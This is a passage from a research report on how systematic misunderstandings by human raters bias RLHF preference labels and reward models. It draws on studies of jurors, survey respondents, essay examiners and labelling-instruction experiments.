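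These figures treat each pair separately, but a reward model has to find patterns that hold across many pairs. In the 80% example, the rubric predicts 88% of the raters' labels. The default predicts 92%, since raters follow it on all the pairs where the two agree and on 60% of the rest. A reward model that learned to favour long, friendly answers would match more of these labels than one that had learned the rubric perfectly. The two models would match equally many if c were 1/2.

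Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar calculation about stress. They suppose that distressing work shifts some raters' preferences in the same direction, and show that collecting more labels does not remove this shift from the average. If the share of raters choosing an answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the answer's fitted reward advantage rises by about 0.12. Training the language model can then magnify the effect. Under ideal conditions, training multiplies the odds that the model writes the favoured answer rather than the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and have no evidence that stress has shifted any company's labels.

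### Evidence from deliberately corrupted labels

Developers have long allowed for random error. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method, assumed when fitting its reward function that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to c = 0.9. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a version that estimates this share from the data, and notes that the earlier work didn't explain its choice of 10%.

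Shen and colleagues tested much more noise than that. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs in four public datasets, which is the error rate from random guessing at c = 0.4. Their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without reversing, as expected in the first case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found a trend with perfect labels that persisted when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The fit was slightly looser, perhaps because it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

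Accuracy alone understates the harm done by random labelling errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved one model's average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. The first model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The correlation between reward and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels no longer contained any information about preference. A reward model can therefore develop a bias towards long answers even if no rater has one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) likewise found that noisy labels and distracting features did more damage together.

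The clearest demonstration of shared error is a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), written for researchers who train language software on hand-labelled data. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items with known correct labels and corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the mistakes were random, the network did better than its test score suggested, because it was often right where the test label was wrong. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement its test score overstated its real performance. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, which many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee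 of good data.

That simulation had five possible labels and no preferences. Another distant parallel comes from arithmetic, where *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that a model trained on data containing its own patterned mistakes did worse than one trained on data with random mistakes at about the same rate.

Results from work closer to preference labelling are more mixed. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from preferences and compared uniform errors with errors that depended on the pair being judged. At a 10% error rate, the pair-dependent errors did more damage in 83% of comparisons. However, some kinds were easier to learn from than uniform errors, particularly in a walking task. In a pole-balancing task, an AI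 judge that was wrong on 46% of pairs still trained a far better controller than uniform errors at the same rate, because most of its mistakes were on nearly identical images. Choosing the worse of two almost equal answers does little harm, so a default does more harm when it leads raters to choose a much worse answer, as Nadia did.

Shared errors can even be harmless if the training method can correct for them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on seven levels of preference strength, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Moving every label by one level made almost no difference, because the models learned where to put the boundaries between levels. Replacing a large enough share of the labels at random did harm the models. Learned boundaries can correct for a shared habit of using the scale too generously, but not for a preference for long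 answers, which affects some pairs and not others.

Real raters' errors seem to lean in particular directions. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, so their ratings did not scatter evenly around everyone else's. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't show that those raters misunderstood the task.

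### What the model leaves out

The model treats understanding as all or nothing on each pair. Nadia half understands the priority rule, so she would probably apply it to a dangerous error but not to one that looks harmless. Partial understanding like this makes c depend on the pair. Several recent noise models allow for this. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) assumes errors are more likely on close comparisons, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as length, since long answers take raters more effort. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

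The average of c can then be misleading. Suppose c is 0.9 on easy pairs and 0.3 on an equal number of hard ones, and the shared default always favours the wrong answer. The average is 0.6, which is above the threshold. If c were 0.6 on every pair, a majority vote of five raters would be right 68% of the time. With the mix of easy and hard pairs, the vote would be right on 99% of the easy pairs and 16% of the hard ones, or 58% overall.

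Raters also aren't independent if they share a trainer, an office or a misleading example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The value of c also changes as raters learn. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 between two equal batches of work, the early and late labels on pairs where the default favours the wrong answer would cancel out, and the fitted reward difference would be zero.

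### Which test items reveal comprehension

Even with these complications, misreading is hard to see because the rubric and the default give the same answer on most pairs. A comprehension test made from a random sample of ordinary work has the same weakness. If the two agree on 16 of 20 test items, a rater who always applied the default would score 80%.

The useful items are those on which the rubric and the likely default disagree. The leap-year pair is one, because the accuracy rule favours A while length, warmth and apparent expertise all favour B. A few items on which the two agree are still worth including, because the combination helps to separate wrong rules from guesses:

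| Rater | Score where rubric and default agree | Score where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies the rubric | 100% | 100% |
| c = 0.4, otherwise guesses | 70% | 70% |
| c = 0.4, otherwise uses the default | 100% | 40% |
| Always uses the default | 100% | 0% |

A rater who scores well below 50% in the last column is probably following some other rule, because guessing would rarely produce such a low score on a long enough test.

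The test's author has to suspect a default before writing items that test for it, and needs separate items for length, tone and confidence. If the shorter answer is always right, raters can pass by learning to choose short answers. The guidelines must also clearly settle the right answer to each item, or raters will fail because the wording is ambiguous. Scores on these items are also a poor guide to the overall error rate. Raters with c = 0.4 and a shared default would get 60% of these items wrong, but only 12% of ordinary pairs.

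## Studies of jurors, survey respondents and examiners

Jurors, survey respondents and examiners all have to apply a standard that somebody else wrote. Ordinary labelling rarely includes items where a rule conflicts with a reader's likely default judgement, but psychologists studying juries and surveys have designed experiments around such items. In the best experiments on jurors and respondents, the researchers knew the correct answer, so they could count misunderstandings directly instead of inferring them from disagreement.

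### Jurors and legal language

Before an American jury decides a case, the judge instructs it on the law. Many judges use pattern instructions, which are standard texts that committees of judges and lawyers draft for repeated use. Randall (2019) quotes one about witnesses' memory: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." California replaced it in 2003 with a plain version, which *Tackling Legalese* (2014) quotes for comparison: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

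In 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow tried to find out which features of legal language make jury instructions hard to understand. Steele and Thornburg, in *Jury Instructions*, a 1988 law review article, call theirs probably the most thorough linguistic study of the subject. The Charrows asked 35 people called for jury service in Maryland to put 14 pattern instructions into their own words. People seemed to be confused by verbs turned into nouns (such as "recollection"), phrases beginning with "as to", misplaced phrases, multiple negatives and passive verbs. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions without these features and tested the new versions on 48 other jurors.

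Comprehension rose by 35% overall, by 93% for an instruction on agency (the law on acting for someone else), and by 52% for one on the use of evidence. Steele and Thornburg don't say whether these are percentages of the original score, but they almost certainly are, since a rise of 93 percentage points would mean that hardly anyone understood the old instruction and nearly everyone understood the new one. Some of the instructions that improved covered difficult concepts, which is evidence against lawyers' common argument that jurors struggle because the law is hard and that better writing therefore won't help.

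Steele and Thornburg ran a similar test on 60 people waiting for jury service in Dallas. Each person heard five instructions, some in the pattern version and some rewritten, and explained each one after hearing it once. The researchers scored each legally important point as right, wrong or left out. People correctly paraphrased 13% of the points in the pattern instructions and 25% in the rewritten ones. Both figures probably understate comprehension, because people may understand a point but forget to mention it, and these people had no trial to relate the rules to.

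Tests that ask direct questions give higher scores. Elwork, Alfini and Sales showed 314 paid volunteers in Nebraska a video of a judge reading instructions, then asked each a series of short questions. For a murder case, the volunteers answered 51% of the questions correctly after the pattern instructions, 66% after a first rewrite and 80% after a second. Nearly half of the improvement came from the second rewrite. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who heard pattern instructions scored no better than people who heard none. Severance and Loftus (1982), in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, also found that people understood rewritten instructions better than the pattern text.

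Later studies of plain English also found gains, though not always large ones. *Tackling Legalese* reports two experiments in which passive verbs and presupposed information were associated with poorer comprehension. In Randall and Graf (2014), the largest gain for a single instruction was from 61% to 82%. Randall's 2019 work on jury instructions is one of the few to include workers from the same pool as preference labellers. Some of its participants came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited most of its raters in 2022. Plain English improved comprehension, as did a written text to follow while listening, and the Mechanical Turk workers gained more than undergraduates did.

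### When jurors talk it over

Deliberation seems to correct only some of jurors' misunderstandings. Steele and Thornburg describe a study from the early 1970s in which Forston tested 114 experienced jurors individually, then retested them in groups of six that had to agree on every answer. The groups scored 10% to 14% better than the average individual, though some of that gain may have come from practice, because the jurors had already seen the questions. Of the groups that heard criminal instructions, 86% still gave a wrong answer about what constitutes proof of guilt.

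Discussion can also spread an error. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington recorded mock juries and analysed one in detail. Its members made seven incorrect statements about the judge's instructions, and other jurors corrected only one. In a Texas civil case, one juror repeatedly told the rest that "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) was the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court let the verdict stand, reasoning that misinterpreting the instructions was not misconduct.

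Discussion, like majority voting, does little to correct an error that most of the group shares. If a company lets raters settle difficult cases in a chat channel, they may agree on a wrong answer unless someone who knows the intended one takes part.

### Simpler words and simpler concepts

Most rewriting experiments changed the vocabulary, grammar and order of an instruction all at once, so they can't show which change helped. Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017) tried to separate the effects by pooling earlier studies. Their analysis, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, covered 121 instructions from 75 studies with 12,184 participants, nearly three quarters of them students. The researchers scored each instruction for the complexity of its language, the complexity of its concepts, its length, the proportion of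 supplementary material around the key principles, and whether participants had it in writing.

Participants' verdicts followed the instructions more closely when the concepts were simpler and when there was less supplementary material. Simpler language, a shorter text and a written copy made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that difficult legal concepts are the main obstacle, which seems to contradict the Charrows.

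The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. The Charrows asked people to explain an instruction, whereas Baguley and colleagues looked at verdicts. They expected jurors to convict more often if they applied an instruction that mostly set out what makes someone guilty of murder. This test is crude because a juror can apply the definition of murder perfectly and acquit. The analysis also compares different experiments, which varied in their cases and participants as well as in their instructions. It is therefore weaker evidence on whether plain language aids comprehension than a controlled comparison of an instruction with its rewrite. But it gives a reason to doubt that people who can explain a rule more clearly will make better decisions with it.

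Two of the findings are relevant to shortening guidelines. Cutting the supplementary text around the key rules seemed to help, but simply having fewer words did not. Shorter instructions also went with harsher verdicts, whatever their subject. The researchers suggest that jurors with less to consider may feel more confident and have fewer doubts.

### Jurors who judge by a typical crime

Vicki Smith, a psychologist at Northwestern University, studied people who had their own definition of a crime before they heard the legal one. In 1991 she asked people to list the features of several crimes. They typically described robbery as an armed person taking money or valuables from a home. In law, robbery means taking property from a victim by force or the threat of force, even if the robber is unarmed and the property isn't valuable.

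People seemed to use these pictures as prototypes. When they read short descriptions of crimes that all met the legal definition, they convicted more often if the case looked typical, whether or not they had heard the judge's definition.

Smith (1993), in *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, then tried several ways of getting people to use the law instead. In her first experiment, 85 psychology students listened to recorded instructions and gave verdicts on 12 cases. The legal definition of burglary required knowingly entering a building, without authority, intending to commit a felony. In a typical case, Hal picks the lock of a house while the owners are on holiday and takes their stereo. In an atypical one, Art climbs through the window of the warehouse he was sacked from and tries to burn it down. Both men meet the definition, although Art steals nothing. Other cases involved no burglary,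 such as one in which a man picks up a cassette recorder in a park.

Her last experiment used kidnapping and 94 students. One group heard the legal definition preceded by a short passage correcting common beliefs about kidnapping. The table gives the percentage of guilty verdicts in these two experiments:

| Case | Correct verdict | Charge named, no definition | Charge and definition | Definition and corrections |
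|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical burglary | Guilty | 99% | 100% | not tested |
| Atypical burglary | Guilty | 22% | 39% | not tested |
| Theft or robbery charged as burglary | Not guilty | 77% | 11% | not tested |
| Typical kidnapping | Guilty | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Atypical kidnapping | Guilty | 57% | 69% | 90% |
| Resembles kidnapping but is not | Not guilty | 39% | 17% | 16% |

The definition made students much better at rejecting cases that were not burglary, but helped them much less to recognize real burglaries that looked unusual. Smith tentatively suggests that rejecting a case takes only partial knowledge of the definition. A student who remembers that burglary involves unlawful entry can acquit the man in the park, but needs the whole definition to see why Art is guilty.

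The standard definition probably helped students recognize atypical crimes a little. Recognition improved in all four experiments, by 17, 13, 5 and 12 percentage points. Smith concludes that the definition didn't help, but each group had only about 20 to 30 students, and no single difference was large enough to rule out chance. Many students who had just heard the definition still acquitted people who were guilty under it.

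A further check suggests that the individual requirements were not too hard to apply. Smith gave the burglary cases to 20 other students and asked whether the facts met each requirement in turn. These students found all three requirements met in 93% of typical cases and 88% of atypical ones. Because the questions stated the requirements, they didn't have to remember the definition, so the result can't show whether students working from memory forgot part of it or relied on the prototype instead. In either case, people who could answer the separate questions correctly would not necessarily have reached the right verdict from memory.

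Smith also left out the name of the crime, hoping that students would then have no prototype to use, but they supplied their own names. In the burglary experiment, almost half called it "breaking and entering", which happened to suit the cases. These students convicted in 82% of the atypical cases, against 60% for students who chose other names. When Smith repeated the experiment with kidnapping, at least 90% guessed the name, and leaving it out brought no reliable improvement. Similarly, if a company replaced "helpful" with "Criterion 3", its raters might soon think of it as helpfulness again.

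In another experiment, Smith told students not to rely on their own notion of kidnapping and to disregard how typical the facts sounded. These students convicted in 65% of the atypical cases, compared with 60% for students who heard only the definition. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The corrections worked far better. Students heard that kidnapping does not require a ransom demand, although many people believe it does, and that it does not require a child victim, a custody battle or taking the victim anywhere. Convictions in atypical cases rose from 69% to 90%, with no rise in wrongful convictions. In the leap-year example, this approach would mean giving Nadia the definition on page 31 and also telling her that a major error need not be dangerous or obvious.

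Smith could write such a passage because her earlier study had shown what people wrongly believed. She also tested the corrections on cases that fitted them closely. In one of the two atypical kidnappings, drug dealers lock up an adult investigator in the hide-out where they caught him, and ask for no ransom. The passage had just explained that kidnapping doesn't require a child victim, a ransom or moving the victim. It may have helped less with cases that were unusual in other ways. All the students were undergraduates, and the cases were short and unambiguous, with no conflicting testimony.

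### Survey respondents and ordinary words

Official surveys define everyday words in ways that respondents may not expect. In one US government survey, "household furniture" covered tables, chairs and beds but not lamps. Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, gave people descriptions of fictional households and had professional interviewers ask them questions about these households from real surveys, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half of the descriptions fitted the question easily, such as the purchase of an end table, and half fitted it awkwardly, such as the purchase of a floor lamp.

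Some interviewers followed the standard rule in survey research, reading each question as written and leaving its meaning to the respondent, so that everyone would hear the same words. The others could explain the official definitions when a respondent asked or seemed to have misunderstood. When a case was easy to match to the definitions, respondents were right at least 97% of the time under both methods. When it was hard to match, they were right 28% of the time with standard interviewers and 87% of the time with interviewers who could explain the definitions.

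This is probably the clearest demonstration that people can handle ordinary cases almost perfectly and still lack a definition they need. Clarification took time, and the more flexible interviews were about three times as long. The experiment also deliberately made half the cases awkward, a much higher proportion than in a normal survey, so the overall gain from clarification would be smaller in real use.

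Conrad and Schober (2000) later tried both methods in a national telephone survey, interviewing people twice about their own homes and purchases. The first interview always followed the standard rule. In the second, people who could get explanations were more likely to change their answers, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better. Respondents had evidently misunderstood some of the questions without realising it.

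### Definitions that nobody opens

An online survey has no interviewer to notice when a respondent is confused, but it can define difficult words. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-Use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, tested whether people would use such definitions. In their first experiment, only about one respondent in seven opened any. People were more willing to look up technical terms than everyday ones, and less willing when it took more clicks. In a second experiment, respondents used definitions much more when they could see them by moving the mouse over a word than when they had to click.

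The preference for technical terms fits the research on the illusion of knowing. It is a problem for guideline writers, who often give special definitions to familiar words such as "concise" and "complete". Making definitions easier to open should help more with unfamiliar terms than with these.

Together with Schober and Conrad's result, the low use of definitions suggests that putting a definition one click away does little to prevent errors on awkward cases. Low use doesn't by itself show that respondents made errors, because some knew the intended meaning or had a case where no definition would change the answer.

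People also skip instructions on the screen. In *Instructional Manipulation Checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) showed participants a question about sport below a block of text, in which they hid an instruction to ignore the question and click on the title of the page. In the first study, 46% failed to do so, and a well-known effect of changing a question's wording appeared only among those who passed the check. Including careless readers could therefore hide a real difference.

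In a second study, participants who didn't follow the page's instructions saw it again until they did. Their later answers resembled those of people who had passed the first time. At least some of them could follow instructions once they had a reason to read them.

This kind of check measures attention better than comprehension. The question about sport looked self-explanatory, so skipping the text above it was a reasonable way to save effort, and those who did read the text had no difficult rule to interpret. A rater could pass every such check and still misunderstand what the guidelines mean by "major error". A rater who already knows the rules may also fail a check because she no longer rereads the page.

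### Examiners who already have an impression

Essay markers resemble preference raters more closely than jurors do, because they judge many texts by the same rubric, usually after some training and often for pay. *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (Lumley, 2002) studied four experienced and reliable raters who marked an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The test's rubric asked for separate scores on fulfilling the task, presentation, organisation and grammar. The raters scored 24 texts as normal, then another 24 while thinking aloud.

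All four raters followed a similar order: they read the text and formed an impression of it, scored each criterion, and then reviewed the scores. Scoring the criteria was difficult because the scale could not describe every combination of faults, so the raters had to decide which description was closest to the text. They tried to stay near the scale's wording but were also strongly influenced by their first impression, and Lumley found no clear rule for how they settled conflicts between the two. When a rater explained a score in terms of the rubric, she could therefore have been partly fitting the scale to a judgment she had already made.

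These raters nevertheless gave consistent scores. Lumley attributes this to training and additional guidance on difficult cases, which gave raters shared ways to handle what the scale left out. If so, their consistency came partly from these shared habits as well as the rubric, and a newcomer with the same document might score quite differently. Four raters are too few to show how common the pattern is. Thinking aloud may also change how people work, and it captures only what they notice and can put into words.

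*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) shows more directly that an impression can alter judgments of separate qualities. In the experiment, 118 students watched a video interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his appearance and accent were the same in both. Students who saw the warm version tended to rate his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, whereas those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. Students didn't recognise that their liking for him had affected these ratings, and some believed that these qualities had affected how much they liked him. Asking raters whether a friendly tone swayed their accuracy scores is therefore unlikely to establish whether it did.

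Trained examiners don't all show the halo effect to the same extent. Engelhard (1994), in *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition*, analysed how 15 raters had scored 264 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13). Two of the raters seemed to score every criterion from an overall impression instead of judging each one separately. About 80% of all ratings fell in the two middle categories of the scale, which hides differences between essays even when it produces good agreement. The analysis could detect halo only in raters whose scores were unusually uniform compared with the others', so it might miss a halo effect that all the raters shared.

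### What training and rubrics change

*Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after they were trained to score an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. The raters scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language. Weigle used a statistical model to separate each rater's severity from the quality of the essays and to measure how predictably each rater scored.

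Before training, the newcomers tended to be harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more predictable, but clear differences in severity remained. Weigle concludes that training is better at making raters consistent with themselves than at making them agree with one another. Predictable severity is easy to correct statistically. The study had only 16 raters and no untrained comparison group, so some of the change may have come from practice.

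The broadest evidence on rubrics in education comes from *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007), a review of 75 studies. It found that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they list separate criteria, suit the topic, and come with examples or training. In studies that reported how often two raters gave exactly the same score, most figures were between about 55% and 75%. The review found much less evidence that a rubric by itself makes scores more valid, meaning better measures of the intended quality.

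The review doesn't show how much each feature adds, because teachers who write a topic-specific rubric may also choose better examples and train their raters more carefully. Its conclusion about reliability is still useful for preference labelling, since it suggests that a list of criteria works best alongside examples and rater training. A company that copies the list without the examples leaves out part of what was associated with better agreement.

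### What carries over to preference raters

The jury and survey experiments tested people who had just been given the rules. Preference raters may apply the same guidelines for months, with feedback and a copy to consult, so we shouldn't expect them to recognise only 39% of unusual cases or to miss 72% of awkward definitions. The general pattern is more likely to carry over: people did well on typical cases, did badly when a familiar word was defined more broadly or narrowly than usual, and rarely knew which kind they were facing.

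Jurors decide one serious case and, according to Steele and Thornburg's survey of people who had recently served, most try to use their instructions. Preference raters have more reasons to hurry. A rater paid 50 cents for a two-minute comparison earns $15 an hour, but only $12 if she spends another 30 seconds on each one checking a definition. The web respondents wouldn't open definitions even though they earned nothing extra for answering each question faster, so raters paid by the task may skip definitions even more often. Unlike anonymous respondents, though, raters can lose their jobs for poor work, which gives them a motive to read the definitions.

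Differences in severity matter less for preference labels than for exam marks. A strict examiner who takes a point off every essay may cause a candidate to fail, but a strict rater who takes a point off both answers still prefers the same one. Comparing answers doesn't cancel a halo effect, because the effect favours a warm answer over a dry one.

The largest difference from preference labelling is that the law and the survey agency had fixed their definitions, so Smith could count each acquittal of Art as a mistake. Where preference guidelines leave a word such as "helpful" to the rater, she makes no mistake by relying on her own prototype. The experiments on prototypes apply only where the guidelines give a word a narrower, wider or stranger meaning than the rater would have assumed.

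## Experiments that change the wording, detail or examples of labelling instructions

Jurors and survey respondents often made mistakes where a rule differed from what they would have assumed. Researchers can test whether better instructions prevent such errors in labelling work by giving the same items to groups of raters who differ only in the instructions they receive. In the six studies below, participants classified photographs, posts and documents, copied information from a picture, outlined surgical instruments or wrote questions. None of the studies asked people to choose between two AI answers, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

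### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which leave part of the decision to whoever applies them. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because its author has to think through the cases beforehand, and it will still give the wrong result in some cases the author didn't foresee. A standard is quick to write, but everyone who applies it has to work out what it means. Scholars usually predict that rules are worth the extra work when similar cases come up often, and that standards are better when cases are rare and varied.

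Preference guidelines contain both rules, such as a limit of 80 words, and standards, such as OpenAI's exception for an answer that is "much" more helpful and only "slightly" less truthful.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested the distinction on 307 people from the online platform Prolific. Each person sorted the same 100 photographs of building entrances into those that were barrier-free for wheelchair users and those that weren't. The researchers randomly assigned one of three instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

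- **Standard:** wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.
- **Incomplete rules:** there must be no steps, except a small doorstep or kerb if technically necessary, and ramps must be easy to use and safe.
- **Rules:** there must be no steps, except a doorstep or kerb up to 2 cm high (judged by eye), and ramps must be easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail.

About half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

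| Instructions | Accuracy | Images that gave the rater trouble | Raters who said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
| Rules | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |

Raters given rules were 10.7 percentage points more accurate than raters given the standard, a relative gain of 14%. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, a relative gain of 2.4%, though the paper reports it as 3%. Raters with both rules and a bonus were the most accurate, at 87.5% according to the abstract and 86.7% according to the results section. They were also the slowest, taking 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than raters with the standard and no bonus.

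The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among raters who had the full rules. Similarly, raters who took longer were more accurate if they had the full rules, but not if they had either of the other sets of instructions. This fits the prediction that payment reduces satisficing but doesn't help raters who don't know the rule.

The main weakness is that one of the researchers made the answer key by labelling the photographs with the same rules that only one group saw. A rater given the standard might reasonably decide that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible, and be marked wrong. The errors roughly fit this explanation. For entrances labelled barrier-free in the key, the groups' average accuracy ranged only from 86% to 95%. For the other entrances, raters averaged 60% with the standard and 76% with the rules.

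Laux and colleagues reply that raters with the rules still made errors, that differing interpretations are undesirable on matters like accessibility, and that they took the rules from German building codes. Those are good reasons to use the rules, but they don't show that raters without them misunderstood their instructions. The experiment mainly measures how raters label when the instructions leave out a decision their author has already made.

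Most raters with incomplete instructions did not seem to notice that anything was missing. Of all 307 raters, 265 called their instructions clear or very clear. Only 104 had the full rules, so at least 161 of the other 203 called instructions that left out the handrail clear or very clear. Like "major" in Nadia's guidelines, "accessible" is a familiar word and doesn't prompt readers to ask for a definition.

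### One standard or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, draw a related distinction between two possible aims of labelling projects. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own beliefs, as in a survey, while in prescriptive labelling they apply a single belief set out in the guidelines. A rater who, in Coyne's terms, extends the designers' judgment is doing prescriptive labelling.

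In a prescriptive project, disagreement among raters is a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. In a descriptive project, it may be what the researchers wanted to find, but it may also come from carelessness, and without a correct answer it is hard to tell which. Röttger and colleagues argue that projects that don't choose between these aims produce data that neither records the range of opinion nor applies one opinion consistently. AlpacaFarm may be an example, since it told raters to follow their own preferences but selected raters who agreed with the authors.

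To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They assigned 20 workers at random to each of three versions:

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
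| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines, behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's, but for more than two raters.

The short definition did not improve agreement. It defined hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members, so raters still had to decide what counted as abusive. They also disagreed on much the same posts as raters who gave their personal opinion, so Röttger and colleagues suggest that raters given the definition also tended to apply their own views.

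The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the researchers did not compare the labels with an answer key. The 20 raters may therefore have applied the guidelines as intended or shared a simplified version of them. The published figures imply that the more common label made up roughly 80% of answers in all three groups, so the raters did not reach higher agreement by giving nearly every post the same label.

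The choice of posts also favoured a large effect. Three earlier raters had split two to one on every post, which left more room for improvement than an ordinary sample would. Raters can agree very well on clear cases even with minimal guidelines.

Most of the third group must have opened the link, which is surprising given that only about one in seven web survey respondents opened any definition. The third group may have looked because they earned at least £16 an hour, or because the question referred to criteria that the screen did not show.

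The third version is clearly the best for a company that wants raters to apply one policy consistently. But if the company wants to know what users think, the same 93.7% would be worrying, because it would suggest that raters were applying the guideline author's opinions instead of their own.

### Longer text and added pictures

In both experiments the most successful instructions were longer than the others, but extra length doesn't always help. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, asked 708 Mechanical Turk workers and 156 employees of four labelling companies to outline surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Each person worked from only one of three versions of the instructions:

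- 168 words, covering the most common situations.
- 446 words, which added counterexamples and uncommon situations, such as text that covers part of the image.
- 961 words with pictures, which also covered rare situations.

The researchers scored each outline by the Dice coefficient, which measures its overlap with a reference outline:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the rater's outline + area inside the reference outline).

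A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0 means no overlap, usually because the rater missed the instrument or marked something else, and the researchers counted it as a severe error.

The 446-word version had almost no effect on severe errors, with a median increase of 0.4% across the four companies and Mechanical Turk. Rädsch and colleagues found that severe errors were between 13.6% and 52.3% lower with the picture version than with the 446-word text, for every company and on Mechanical Turk. In their statistical model, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest text, which would reduce a 50% risk to 27%.

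The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossing instruments. When raters found an instrument, they outlined it no more accurately than before. The third version therefore helped them recognise what to mark, which is closer to comprehension than to skill with the drawing tool.

It isn't certain that the pictures were responsible, because the third version also had more than twice as many words as the second and covered more situations. To stop information leaking from the fuller instructions, Rädsch and colleagues tested the versions from shortest to longest, with at least ten days between them. They used different raters each time, but anything else that changed over those weeks could also have affected the comparison.

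The choice of workforce mattered even more than the instructions. A company employee's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker in the same conditions, though the two groups used different software. The pictures also reduced severe errors less on Mechanical Turk than at a typical company. Instructions that work well for trained staff may therefore help casual workers less.

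Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional raters at five companies and kept 298 responses after removing careless ones. Respondents named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of difficulty concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most wanted their clients to spend more time and resources on instructions. They expected both fuller text and pictures to help, but the experiment found a benefit only from pictures.

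### Whether raters find instructions clear

Other raters have been more positive. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, showed 167 Mechanical Turk workers screenshots of 135 real tasks, each from a different employer, and collected three ratings per task. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), the tasks averaged 4.25 for vocabulary, 4.07 for logical order and 3.99 for how well they specified what workers should submit. Overall, 125 of the tasks scored at least 3. Workers were less confident that they could give correct answers, averaging 3.60.

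This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey of professionals. The professionals named causes of problems they had met, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers looked at tasks they hadn't tried. A confusing rule may cause no trouble until a worker meets a case that depends on it. Wu and Quinn also had an expert check the tasks against common advice. Of the tasks where it was relevant to explain how the employer would decide whether to accept the work, 77% did not do so. Employers with bad instructions may also have had poor results and left the platform before the study, which would make the remaining tasks look better than average.

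Laux and colleagues' results give another reason to be cautious about these ratings, since people can find instructions clear even when the rule they need to decide a case is missing. A company that asks raters whether its guidelines are clear will mostly learn whether the guidelines are easy to read.

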